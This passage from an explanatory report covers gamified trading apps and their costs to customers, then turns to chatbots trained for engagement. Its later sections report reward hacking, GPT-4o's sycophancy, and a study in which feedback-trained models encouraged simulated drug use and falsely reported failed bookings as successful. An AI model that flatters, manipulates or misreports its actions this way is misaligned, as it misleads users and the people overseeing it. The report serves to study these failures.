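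The customers also differed in ways unrelated to app design. Users of feature-heavy apps had lower incomes than customers of the other apps, according to the FCA, but their median income was still well above the £23,800 of the median British taxpayer.

### How to count a large loss

Gathergood and colleagues called a loss large if it exceeded 2% of the customer's income for the seven months, counting only losses the customer locked in by selling. For someone on the median income, the threshold is £426. After adjustment for age, gender and how long the account had been open, large losses were 4.8 percentage points more common on high-feature apps than on low-feature ones. The paper's overview lists income among the adjustments, but the regressions use it only to scale returns and losses.

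That measure probably makes the high-feature apps look better than they should, because their customers had much smaller portfolios. A customer with the median income and median portfolio for a high-feature app would have to lose about 31% of the portfolio to reach the threshold, compared with about 4% for the equivalent customer of a low-feature app.

Leaving out unsold investments has the opposite effect, because people who never sell can't be counted as having a large loss. Dividing the last row of the table by the row above it gives the rate among customers who had realised a gain or loss. By that measure, large losses were more common on low-feature apps (about 18%) than on high-feature ones (about 14%), perhaps only because portfolios on the low-feature apps were ten times larger.

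Returns on investments that customers still held don't follow a simple pattern either. Relative to income, these returns were 4.2 percentage points worse on high-feature apps than on low-feature ones, but 12.7 points worse on medium-feature apps. If each additional feature made returns worse, the medium group's returns should have fallen between the other two.

Portfolio size may explain part of this. If everyone's investments had risen 10%, the median low-feature customer would have gained about 5% of seven months' income and the median medium-feature customer about 0.4%, even if they were equally skilled. Low-feature customers had also held their accounts for longer, so more of them had probably bought before prices rose. The researchers adjusted for account age but couldn't see when customers had bought each investment.

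### The part played by crypto and CFDs

Where apps offered cryptocurrency, 67% of customers held or traded it. Where they offered CFDs, 21% used them, typically with leverage of ten to one. Two-fifths of CFD positions had leverage of 20 to one, at which a 5% move against the customer wipes out their stake. Among customers with access to these products, 38% had at least nine-tenths of their portfolio in them.

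The researchers reran their analysis, controlling for whether each customer had used CFDs and whether they had used cryptocurrency. The high-feature apps' shortfall in realised returns fell from 1.30% of income to 0.07%, indistinguishable from zero. The gap in large losses fell from 4.8 percentage points to 0.8. CFD use raised the chance of a large loss by 10 percentage points and cryptocurrency use by 0.6.

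A rough calculation shows where the shortfall in realised returns went. CFD users' returns were lower by 3.46% of income, and cryptocurrency users' by 0.88%, although the second figure could be due to chance. If 21% of high-feature customers used CFDs and 67% used cryptocurrency, then

0.07 + (0.21 × 3.46) + (0.67 × 0.88) ≈ 1.4

which is close to the original 1.30. CFDs account for about half of the total, even though only about one customer in five used them.

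Gathergood and colleagues conclude that these two products could account for nearly all of the underperformance on high-feature apps. This fits the returns fairly well. For investments that customers still held, the paper's text gives a remaining disadvantage of 1.3 points, but its regression table shows an advantage of that size, which could again be due to chance. The conclusion fits large losses less well, since a sixth of the gap in large losses remained. It also doesn't explain the poor returns on medium-feature apps, which sold neither product.

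The results also depend on the period studied. Cryptocurrency did badly during the study, and cryptocurrency users' unsold investments did worse than other people's by 11.8% of income. In a year when Bitcoin rose sharply, the same apps might have appeared to make their customers richer.

### An index borrowed from gambling research

The survey behind the FCA's *Gaming trading* also checked for trading that resembled problem gambling. Psychologists usually identify problem gamblers with a nine-item questionnaire, which asks, for example, whether people have bet more than they could afford to lose. Researchers replaced "gambling" with "investing" in the questions and put them to users of five trading apps. About 3.75% scored high enough to count as problem gamblers, close to the 4.1% among people who gamble.

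Account records contain no such answers, so gambling researchers infer a problem from behaviour. Some look for patterns that predict which customers will ask a betting site to ban them, or which will score highly on the survey. Others take the psychiatric criteria for gambling disorder and look for behaviour in the records that resembles each one. Gathergood and colleagues had no data on bans and no linked survey answers, so they took the second approach. They chose eight behaviours and set a threshold for each with the help of Mark Griffiths, a gambling researcher and co-author of the paper.

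The table shows each threshold and how much more often high-feature customers met it than low-feature customers did, after adjusting for age, gender and account age.

| Behaviour | Threshold | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent trading | More than one trade a day on average | +8.1 |
| High turnover | Portfolio replaced at least seven times in seven months | +7.5 |
| Day trading | At least once | +21.3 |
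| Night trading | More than one trade for every five nights, between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. | +1.9 |
| Frequent deposits | More than one manual deposit a week | +1.1 |
| Deposit and withdrawal on the same day | At least once | +3.6 |
| No diversification | Never more than one asset, excluding funds | +4.4 |
| Investing while in arrears | Over £100 invested while at least 90 days behind on a debt | +0.9 |

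High-feature customers were almost twice as likely as low-feature customers to show signs of what the paper calls "potentially problematic engagement". The gap was much wider among people who met three or four thresholds, which the researchers classed as moderate. This group made up 5.6% of high-feature customers and 0.21% of low-feature ones. Excluding CFD traders lowers the high-feature figure to 1.5%, still about seven times the low-feature one.

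Some of the thresholds are easy to meet. A person whose only investment is one share of Tesla has no diversification, and one who buys a share and sells it the same day has day traded. Three of the eight behaviours are different ways of trading a lot, so one habit can count three times. CFD traders also have ordinary reasons for meeting several of the thresholds, because the product is meant for short-term bets and keeping a losing position open can require an extra deposit.

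People who met five or more thresholds were 64 percentage points more likely to have a large loss than people who met none, or 54 points after adjusting for CFD and cryptocurrency use. Their realised returns were lower by 32% of income, or about £6,800 over seven months for someone on the median income. These estimates come from a few hundred people, and heavy traders realise more of both their gains and their losses. The researchers describe the index as experimental, and they could not check whether the people it identifies feel that their trading is out of control.

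### Financial distress

Among trading-app customers, 3.8% were in financial distress, compared with 8.4% of the British public. Distress here means being 90 days behind on a debt or bill, having a court judgment for debt, or having recently gone bankrupt or been referred to a debt collector. The rate was 1.9% among users of low-feature apps, 5.1% among users of high-feature apps and 7.3% among CFD users.

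The comparison with the public depends heavily on leaving out anyone who never had more than £100 in the app. Those people made up 58% of the account-holders with credit files, and 18.2% of them were in distress. Including them brings the rate for everyone with an account to about 12%, which is higher than the public's. Some of those left out may have signed up and then realised they couldn't afford to invest, while others may have withdrawn their money when they got into trouble. The records don't show whether distress came before or after trading, so they can't show that the apps caused it.

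### Design, users or products

Three explanations fit the British data. The features may have led people to trade more and take risks they would otherwise have avoided. The losses may also come from self-selection, which accounted for 70% of the gap in trading in the confetti experiment by Chapkovski and colleagues. A third possibility is that some customers of high-feature apps would otherwise have gone to a betting site. A study cited by Gathergood and colleagues found that about 90% of British online gamblers lose money over a year, so for these customers even a high-feature trading app could be an improvement.

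The third possibility is that the products caused the losses, regardless of the app's design. Newall and Weiss-Cohen (2022), in *The Gamblification of Investing*, review evidence on high-frequency stock trading and high-risk derivatives, and argue that these forms of investing lack its usual advantage over gambling. A CFD with leverage of 20 to one is dangerous even on a plain app with no notifications.

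The explanations overlap, which makes the adjustment for products hard to interpret. Removing the effect of CFDs before judging the features is right if customers came to the app wanting CFDs, but if a notification or default setting led them there, the adjustment also removes part of the harm the features caused. The earlier study of a CFD broker's messages found that they increased leverage, so design can affect risk among people who already trade CFDs. How many share buyers, if any, it also turns into CFD traders is unknown, and any estimate of the harm from engagement features depends on that number. The FCA seems to take the possibility of such a shift seriously. TradeInformer's *FCA warns that pushing investors to CFDs and crypto may breach rules* reports a later discussion paper in which the regulator singled out apps that use notifications, game elements and default settings to push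 people towards riskier products.

A broker could settle much of this with a year-long randomised test that removes its app's features for one group and keeps them for another. Both groups would have access to the same products, and the broker would compare their balances and count how many people in each opened their first CFD position. If the balances were the same, the features would not be causing the losses. If the group without the features had more money and fewer CFD traders, the features would be causing losses by leading people to trade CFDs. To measure the effect of CFDs themselves, the broker could delay access to them for another random group while keeping the features the same.

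Existing records could help separate the effect of an app from the effect of who chooses it. About 10% of the customers in the British sample were active on more than one app. Gathergood and colleagues counted each of these customers' accounts separately, but a researcher could compare how the same person trades on a high-feature app and a low-feature one, as the German study did for phones and computers. Any difference might still partly reflect what the person uses each app for, since someone might keep one for savings and another for gambles.

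The researchers asked the firms for the results of any tests they had run on how features affected customers, but none had run such a test by the end of December 2022. Since July 2023, a British rule called the Consumer Duty has required financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to ordinary customers. In a separate review of 12 trading-app firms, the FCA found that all were aware that they needed to use digital features responsibly, which is a much lower standard than measuring what the features do.

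The firms also held little consistent information about customers' education, vulnerability or attitude to risk, so the researchers couldn't tell whether people were taking more risk than they had said they wanted.

### Game-like updates at American brokers

Another approach is to study what happens when an app changes. *Three Essays in Gamification, Innovation, and Cybersecurity* (Yelagin, 2025) examines 142 game-like features introduced by 17 large American brokers. The brokers introduced them at different times, so a single event, such as a market crash, is less likely to explain the results.

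According to LeCompte's *Stock Trading as a Game*, an earlier version of the study, from June 2024, covered 1,419 app updates and trading in 1,404 stocks between 2018 and 2021. Yelagin used the developers' notes to separate game-like updates from bug fixes, and compared small investors' trading after each kind. Bug fixes are a sensible comparison because they also give customers a new version of the app, but no new reason to trade. Yelagin identified small investors' trades from their prices, as Moss did for Robinhood's alerts.

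Small investors' cumulative return was 28% lower and more volatile after game-like updates than after bug fixes. This is presumably a relative difference, so it doesn't mean they lost 28% of their money. A return of 1%, for example, would fall to 0.72%.

Kovbasyuk (2024), in *Gamification of Stock Trading*, a discussion of the paper, reports that game-like updates made small investors trade more intensively but did not increase their number. This suggests that the updates did not work mainly by attracting gamblers, which should have raised the number of traders. But Kovbasyuk points out that the mix of traders may have changed over time, with younger or less sophisticated people joining later. The total could stay the same if reckless customers replaced cautious ones who left.

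Kovbasyuk also criticises Yelagin's measurements. Yelagin counted an update as potentially game-like if its description included words such as "design", "color", "font", "notification", "referral", "reward" or "leaderboard", so a larger font for people with poor eyesight would count. Kovbasyuk suggests using a language model to classify the updates. He also notes that the method for spotting small investors' trades may catch only certain kinds, and that the measure of volatility squares returns without first subtracting their average. He asks what the mechanism is, since a game-like app might distract people from thinking about the investment, and whether any kinds of update help both small investors and the market.

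Redesigns are also hard to compare with bug fixes because their timing differs. Brokers fix bugs when they find them, but they may launch a redesign when they expect customers to be excited about trading. A redesign may also come with new products, and the comparison would then mix the effects of design and products, as in the British data.

Other traders gained from the game-like updates. Trading volume rose, prices became less volatile, and spreads narrowed. Yelagin attributes this to small investors' orders becoming less "toxic", meaning less likely to come from someone who knows more than the firm on the other side. A market maker that expects to lose less to well-informed customers can offer everyone better prices. The market's improvement may therefore come partly from small investors making worse trades. Small investors also benefit from the narrower spreads, but not enough to offset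 their lower returns.

Kovbasyuk concludes that brokers and market makers gain while only small investors lose, and asks whether competition might eventually push brokers towards less game-like apps. Customers would first need to notice that one app was costing them more than another. In Britain, about nine in ten of the sampled customers were active on only one app, so few could make that comparison from their own accounts.

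## An estimate of the harm caused by engagement features

No broker has published a trial showing what its features cost customers, but separate measurements allow a rough estimate. The calculations here are an original illustration, not a published finding, and several inputs are guesses.

### The share of trading that a feature causes

Suppose a customer would make N trades a year on a plain app, and a feature raises that number by a fraction d. The customer now makes N(1 + d) trades, and Nd of them would not have happened otherwise. The share of trades that the feature caused is

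Nd / N(1 + d) = d / (1 + d)

A feature that raises trading by 39% therefore causes 28% of the trades on the customer's record, because the record already includes the extra ones. If the account is worth A, turns over T times a year and loses a fraction c on each round trip, the feature costs the customer

A × T × c × d / (1 + d)

a year. Take a $5,000 account that turns over four times a year and loses 1% per round trip. Trading costs this customer $200 a year, and the question is how much of the $200 to blame on the app.

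Several values of d come from experiments. Chapkovski and colleagues found that confetti and badges raised trading volume by 5.17%. The FCA found 11% more trades with notifications and 12% more with points and a prize draw, and the OSC (2022) found 39% more with points for every trade. The last row of the table instead assumes that design caused the whole sevenfold gap in trades that Gathergood and colleagues found between the median customers of feature-heavy and plain British apps.

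| Source of the increase | Increase in trading | Share of trading caused | Cost to the customer per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confetti and badges | 5.17% | 4.9% | $10 |
| Notifications | 11% | 9.9% | $20 |
| Points with a prize draw | 12% | 10.7% | $21 |
| Points for every trade | 39% | 28.1% | $56 |
| Whole gap between British apps | 600% | 85.7% | $171 |

The $171 gap between the two kinds of app is three times the highest experimental figure and 17 times the lowest, so a simple comparison could overstate the harm caused by design by that much. If self-selection explained 70% of the gap, as in the confetti experiment, design would account for only $51. That is close to the figure for Ontario's points, but this may be a coincidence, since nobody has measured how much of the gap self-selection explains for real brokers.

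Data from a banking app provide another check, because removing a feature measures d/(1 + d) directly. UC Davis' *Game Over?* describes an app that rewarded customers with prize wheels, raffle tickets and scratch cards, until a licensing problem stopped the rewards for 50 days. Log-ins fell by 20% and free bill payments by 18%. If the rewards had been causing a fifth of log-ins, they must have raised log-ins by 25%, which is within the range from the trading experiments. But log-ins aren't trades, and people may react differently to losing a reward than to never having had one.

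### Is the example realistic?

The example customer trades more than most. In the British records, average turnover over seven months was 3.7, or about 6.3 a year, but median turnover was zero. Gathergood and colleagues also found that only 26% of customers on feature-heavy apps replaced their whole portfolio more than once in that time, while the example customer would have replaced theirs about 2.3 times. The median customer reinvested no money from sales, so the formula gives a cost of zero for them.

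The 1% cost is too high for most American shares. Schwarz, Barber and colleagues placed about 85,000 simultaneous orders through six accounts at five brokers for *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades* (2025). A round trip cost an average of 0.07% in the cheapest account and 0.46% in the most expensive, not counting commissions. At those rates, the example customer would pay between $14 and $92 a year, and points with a prize draw would cause $1.50 to $10 of that.

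The $78 difference between the cheapest and most expensive accounts is larger than any of the experimental estimates, so a customer who trades this much could save more by changing broker than by turning off the confetti. But it would be hard to know which broker to pick, because differences in payment for order flow did not explain the differences in price. For the same reason, the SEC's finding about Robinhood's early years is a poor guide to brokers in general.

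The 1% makes more sense if it includes both the spread and a guess at what the customer loses through bad choices. It also fits leveraged trading, because at ten to one, the median leverage for CFD positions in the British records, a spread of 0.1% on the whole position equals 1% of the customer's own money.

### Several features over several years

Most apps have more than one of these features. If notifications, points with a prize draw and confetti each multiplied trading by the amount in the table, together they would raise it by

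1.11 × 1.12 × 1.0517 − 1 ≈ 31%

and cost the example customer $47 a year. The real figure could be lower, because a customer who has already opened the app in response to a notification may not need points to make a trade. It could also be higher if the features reinforce each other, for example if a notification reminds people that they are close to earning a prize.

The cost also builds up over time. A customer who loses $21 a year for ten years ends up about $300 worse off if the money would otherwise have grown by 7% a year. At $56 a year, the loss is about $775. Both figures depend on the features continuing to work for ten years, which the experiments were too short to test.

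### When a feature moves people into a losing product

So far the calculation assumes that customers trade the same things, only more often. But a feature could also lead some of them to switch from shares to CFDs. If it moves a fraction s of all customers, and those customers lose an average of K a year as a result, the average cost per customer is s × K a year.

Australian figures give a rough value for K. ASIC, the country's financial regulator, reports in *Risky business* (2026) that 133,674 retail clients lost more than A$458 million on CFDs in the 2023–24 financial year, or about A$3,400 each. Finance Magnates' *Aussie CFD Traders Got About $27 Million in Refunds After Regulatory Intervention* converts the total to US$308.3 million, or about US$2,300 each. According to ASIC, 68% of retail CFD investors lost money that year. If the other 32% broke even, the average loss per investor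 was about US$1,570. Some of them made a profit, so the true average may be lower.

With K at $1,570, a feature has to move only 1.4% of customers into CFDs to cost as much as the extra trading caused by points with a prize draw ($21 per customer).

The British records lead to a similar estimate. CFD users' realised returns were lower than other customers' by 3.46% of income. For someone on the median income, that is about £740 over seven months, or roughly £1,260 a year. This figure includes the customers who made money. On a £5,000 account with the same turnover and costs, the extra trading would cost £21. A feature would cause the same average loss per customer if it moved 1.7% of customers into CFDs.

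About 21% of British customers who could trade CFDs did so. If app design drew in one in ten of those traders, that would be 2.1% of customers, at an average cost of about $33 per customer using the Australian loss figure. The true proportion is unknown. People who need a nudge to try CFDs may also stake less than those who sought them out, in which case K is too high.

Customers may not always understand that they are making this move. ASIC found problems on 46 CFD firms' websites, including the promotion of "shares" or "commodities" where the firm was selling only CFDs on them. Fees were also just 16% of the Australian losses, so an estimate based on fees alone would miss most of the harm. (The 16% may leave out the spread, which traders pay through the price.)

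Higher leverage can increase the harm. Britain caps retail customers' leverage at between 5 to 1 and 30 to 1, depending on the asset. The FCA has warned that some firms encourage retail clients to register as professionals, who have fewer protections, or send them to related companies abroad. In Australia, 70% of "wholesale" clients, who also give up retail protections, lost money in 2023–24. Their losses totalled A$738 million. Many were presumably richer than retail clients and placed bigger bets, so the total doesn't show what the missing protections cost them.

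Options are harder to include because the evidence conflicts. De Silva and colleagues found that customers lost 5–9% of what they put into options around earnings announcements. At that rate, a feature that led someone to put an extra $240–430 a year into such options would cost them $21. But Bogousslavsky's *An Anatomy of Retail Option Trading* reports relatively small losses on options despite their wide spreads. That study covers $15 billion of trades in shares and options, and can follow individual traders. The option trades were mostly short-term purchases and were heavily concentrated in S&P 500 options. Both results could be right, since index options don't jump in price in the same way when one company reports its earnings. An app that steers people towards index options would do less damage than one that promotes options on whichever company is about to report.

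Cryptocurrency has no stable loss rate at all, so the estimate leaves it out.

### A small average and a few large losses

An average cost of $21 could mean that every customer loses $21, which would be a minor nuisance. It could also mean that one in a hundred loses $2,100 and nobody else loses anything, which could leave some people unable to pay their rent.

Actual losses look more like the second case. The British customers with the most signs of problematic trading made up only 0.35% of the sample, and their realised returns fell short by about £6,800 each. Spread across the whole sample, that is £24 per person, so a small average can hide severe losses for a few people. Most of this shortfall may have nothing to do with app design.

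The average can also be wrong if a feature has a larger effect on the people who lose most. Suppose that 90 out of 100 customers each lose $20 a year through trading and the other ten each lose $1,820. The average loss is $200, as before. Now suppose that a feature causes 5% of the light traders' losses and half of the heavy traders' losses. The average share caused is 9.5%, and 9.5% of $200 is $19. But the true average cost is

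(90 × $1 + 10 × $910) / 100 ≈ $92

which is nearly five times as much. The formula works for a group only if the feature's effect is unrelated to how much people lose. The evidence on this is mixed. In the British experiment, people who knew little about finance responded more strongly to the leaderboard, but people with gambling-like habits didn't, and nobody was trading with borrowed money.

### Costs that don't appear in the account

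The median customer of a feature-heavy British app spent 32 minutes a month longer on it than the median customer of a plain one, or 6.4 hours a year. That time is worth $96 at $15 an hour. If design caused 30% of it, as in the confetti experiment, the cost would be $29, which is more than the $21 cost of extra trading. Some people enjoy looking at prices and wouldn't count this as a loss. But the 3.1% of users who were active for more than 20 hours a month spent as much time on trading as they would on a part-time job.

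Some of the financial harm also falls outside the app and doesn't appear in trading records. Among customers with at least £5,000 invested, 3.2% of those on feature-heavy apps were in financial distress, compared with 0.8% on plain apps. Gathergood and colleagues point out that most people in this position would do better to sell some investments and pay off their debts. At an interest rate of 20%, each £1,000 left unpaid costs £200 a year.

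Regret is common, but it is hard to link to particular features. In an FCA survey, two in five investors said they had regretted buying a "hyped" product. In another survey for the FCA, half of people who bought high-risk investments without advice didn't see losing some money as a possible risk, so they are unlikely to have been knowingly paying for the thrill.

Some evidence also links very active trading to distress. *The Metric Brokers Use to Track Engagement Also Tracks User Demoralisation* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, an American research group. Among men aged 18 to 29 who traded shares every day, 64% described themselves as failures, nearly the same proportion as among daily gamblers. This is only a correlation, and causation could easily run the other way, since a young man who feels he has fallen behind may start trading every day in the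 hope of catching up.

### People who gain

A feature that persuades someone to invest money they would have left in cash can do them a lot of good. In the ten years to January 2025, the FTSE 100 index of large British companies rose about 21% and the S&P 500 about 187%, according to figures in Gathergood and colleagues that appear to leave out dividends. A $5,000 investment would have grown to about $6,050 in the FTSE 100 and about $14,350 in the S&P 500.

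Suppose, more cautiously, that shares beat cash by five percentage points a year. Someone who puts $5,000 into a broad fund and leaves it there gains $250 a year over cash. This offsets the losses of nearly 12 other customers who each lose $21 through extra trading. But a newcomer who trades as much as the example customer spends $200 of that gain on trading and keeps $50.

It is unclear how many people engagement features bring into the market. In the first four months of 2021, British customers opened more than a million accounts with four trading apps, nearly twice as many as with all other investment platforms combined. But free trades, widespread advertising and news of the surge in GameStop's share price may also have drawn customers. Many accounts also hold almost nothing. Among all the British accounts that the researchers could match to a credit file, including unused ones, the median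 portfolio peaked at £20. Kovbasyuk notes that the game-like updates at American brokers did not increase the number of small investors.

People who would otherwise gamble may gain too. Annex 4 of the paper by Gathergood and colleagues cites a study of 700,000 American gamblers, an estimated 96% of whom lost money over five years. Among customers on feature-heavy British apps who sold investments, 45% made a profit on them over the seven months, as did 36% of CFD users. The periods differ, and these figures don't measure how much people lost. But someone who gives up a $500-a-year betting habit and loses $200 a year on shares would be $300 a year better off.

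This benefit depends on trading replacing gambling, and many people may do both. The annex also cites evidence that gamblers are more likely than other people to day trade and to buy cryptocurrency. The comparison also gives little support to CFDs, because their customers lose money at rates not far from those for gambling. In Britain about 80% of CFD customers lose money, according to an FCA figure in Pound Sterling Live's *Even at Major UK Brokers, Most CFD Accounts Lost Money, Report Finds*, and in Australia 85% of retail clients who traded CFDs on options lost money.

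### Adding up the gains and losses

Let p be the fraction of customers whom the features bring into the market, and G what each of them gains in a year. The average net cost per customer is then roughly

A × T × c × d / (1 + d) + s × K − p × G

The table uses the example account and the feature that combines points with a prize draw. It counts a loss of $1,570 for each person moved into CFDs and a gain of $250 for each new investor, assuming that new investors rarely trade. It leaves out lost time, distress and any effect on gambling.

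| Customers moved into CFDs | Customers brought into the market | Average net cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $21 |
| 1% | 5% | $25 |
| None | 10% | −$4 (a small gain) |
| 5% | None | $100 |

All four rows are consistent with the evidence, so we can't tell from the estimate even whether features like these leave customers worse off on average. Even if customers gained on average, that wouldn't excuse the harm, because some would gain by buying an index fund while others lost their savings on CFDs.

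The inputs vary a lot in quality:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in trading from one feature | 5–39% | Randomised experiments, but short and with tiny stakes |
| Cost of trading American shares | 0.07–0.46% | Real orders at real brokers |
| Cost in the example | 1% | Assumption that includes some bad choices |
| Account size and turnover | $5,000, four times a year | Assumption; more active than most customers |
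| Loss per CFD user | About $1,570 a year | Regulator's totals; may be too high |
| Gain per new investor | $250 a year | Assumption about future returns |
| Customers moved into CFDs | 0–5% | Guess |
| Customers brought into the market | 0–10% | Guess |

Researchers have studied the first row most, but moving from the lowest to the highest experimental result changes the example customer's cost by only $46 a year. Moving from no shift into CFDs to a 5% shift changes the average by $78. A broker that can measure only one thing when testing its features would learn more by counting customers who open their first CFD position than by counting trades.

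## How conversational AI comes to be optimised for engagement

A broker that wants more trades can change the lists, alerts and rewards in its app, while a chatbot company can change both its app and what the chatbot writes. Several companies have described how they change their chatbots' replies using records of what users did, such as whether they kept chatting, tapped a heart or came back the next day.

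The language model behind a chatbot could answer the same message in thousands of ways. Developers often make some answers more likely than others by using a reward model, a second model that scores answers. They can train it on the judgements of paid reviewers or on users' behaviour. If the data records only whether people kept chatting, a useful explanation and a cliffhanger can get the same score.

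### Chai's experiments with longer chats

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and simple way of optimising these chatbots for engagement. The researchers took 50 million partial conversations and labelled each reply by what the user did next, so nobody had to judge the reply's quality. One label recorded whether the user kept chatting, and another whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply.

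The chatbot then wrote four possible replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest score. In a 30-day test, Chai gave separate groups of new users different reward models and compared them with a group whose chatbot had none.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
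| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would normally have returned on day 30, the best reward model would have raised that to about 13%. The reward model that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, so a company that chose by conversation length alone would have picked the wrong model for keeping users.

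Some changes raise engagement simply by making the product better. When Chai added a one-second delay to replies, conversations became 3% shorter. The paper is rough, with placeholders for some numbers. It's good evidence that the method can bring people back, but it doesn't measure whether they benefited.

### From a heart to a changed chatbot

Chai's method left the chatbot itself alone and only selected among its replies. Meta used a similar signal to retrain the model, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, explain. People who use the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart. The researchers turned those hearts into a change in the chatbot's behaviour as follows:

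1. They checked that hearts were linked to retention. When the share of replies that a new user hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher.
2. They collected a million replies, along with the conversation before each one and a note of whether it got a heart. Users heart only about one reply in a thousand, so the researchers raised the proportion to one in ten.
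3. They trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart.
4. The chatbot wrote four replies to each of many messages. The reward model scored them, and training made the chatbot more likely to write replies like the winner. Separate reward models did the same for helpfulness and safety.
5. They randomly assigned real users to one of three versions of the chatbot, trained identically except for the weight given to hearts, and counted the hearts each version received.

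Hearts had no weight in the version used for comparison. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The increase came mostly from the chatbot being more cheerful, and it was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

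The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people tend to add one at the end of a pleasant chat. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the comparison version. Training a chatbot to win approval can therefore work against keeping people talking.

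### Meta's AI characters

Another group at Meta made engagement the explicit goal. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They measured engagement in two ways:

breadth = average share of the test period's days (or other intervals) on which a user was active

depth = total engagement ÷ number of users with any engagement

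Suppose 400 of 1,000 users talk to a character during a week, each on half of the days, and send 12,000 messages in total. Breadth is 20%. If depth counts messages, it is 30.

Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta tested eight new versions on the public, each for seven days against the version then in use. Seven did better. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Meta had tried training directly on users' reactions but found them too easy to exploit. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and seldom gave one to a clarifying question that led to a good answer. So Meta relied mainly on trained reviewers, who chose the more engaging of two replies. A reward model turned their choices into scores, using the formula

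P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the scores of the two replies. A lead of one point means that a reviewer should prefer reply A about 73% of the time. Users' reactions only helped to select examples for an earlier stage of training.

This didn't always work. The reward model scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on messages from the public, yet depth fell by 2.9% when real users tried it. Version 12 had overfitted to the reward model, partly by using far more emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning.

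The live test revealed the mistake because version 12 did poorly on engagement, which was what Meta wanted. A version that raised engagement by making people dependent on it would have passed the same test. Meta also ran safety checks, but these can detect only the particular problems they are designed to test for.

### Choosing the version that people come back to

A company can also optimise for engagement without using it in training. It can run an A/B test, trying each of several versions of a chatbot on a random group of users, and keep the version with the highest engagement.

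Slingshot AI optimises Ash, a mental-health chatbot, for engagement. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes eight rounds in which AI agents read Ash's conversations and proposed changes to its standing instructions. Clinicians reviewed up to three candidates per round, and the company tested them on users for about 48 hours. It kept the candidate that brought the most people back the next day, provided it was no worse on safety or sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice).

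The measured gains add up to a 29.4% rise in next-day retention, but the researchers' corrected estimate is 13.2%. The two figures differ because the candidate that scores best in a noisy test has often just been lucky. Suppose three candidates are all exactly as good as the current version, and chance moves each result by about 2% in either direction (one standard deviation). On average, the best of the three will appear to be 1.7% better. After eight such rounds, the company would think it had raised retention by 14% when nothing had changed.

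Slingshot would rather have optimised for patients' symptoms, but these take longer to change, and measuring them requires surveys that many people don't complete. Zhu and colleagues defend retention as a stand-in because Ash's more engaged users tend to improve more. That link could arise because people who feel better keep using the app, so it doesn't show that bringing more people back makes them better. Someone who has recovered may also have no reason to return.

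### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that many complained immediately. When a user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, reported that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

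A small increase in the weight given to users' ratings can make training favour flattery. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main training signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6 if ratings have a weight of 20%, but the flattering one wins by 7.2 to 6.8 if the weight is 40%.

OpenAI could still have stopped the update before release. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI said it launched the update because users in a small live comparison seemed to like it, and that this was the wrong decision.

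Later reporting in The New York Times suggests what some of those signals were. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said that people who tried the winning version, known internally as HH, were more likely to return daily. By then, the daily or weekly return rate had become an important measure for the product team. OpenAI's own account lists "usage patterns" among the things the company examines in live tests, but doesn't say how much they counted in this decision.

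After the failure, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if the company measures satisfaction well, but return visits alone wouldn't have exposed the problem, because HH also did well on that measure. The rollback didn't fully fix the problem. It restored a version from March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic.

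### Manipulation aimed at a few users

GPT-4o flattered so many people that the problem was obvious within days. A chatbot that misled only the people who responded well to being misled would be much harder to detect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulations how ordinary training on feedback could produce such a chatbot.

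Researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, and used other AI models to play the users and rate its answers. In one setting, simulated users with problems such as drug use asked a therapy chatbot for support. In another, simulated users asked an assistant to book a trip with a tool that didn't work. When the users rewarded agreement and good news, the therapy chatbot began to encourage drug use and the assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

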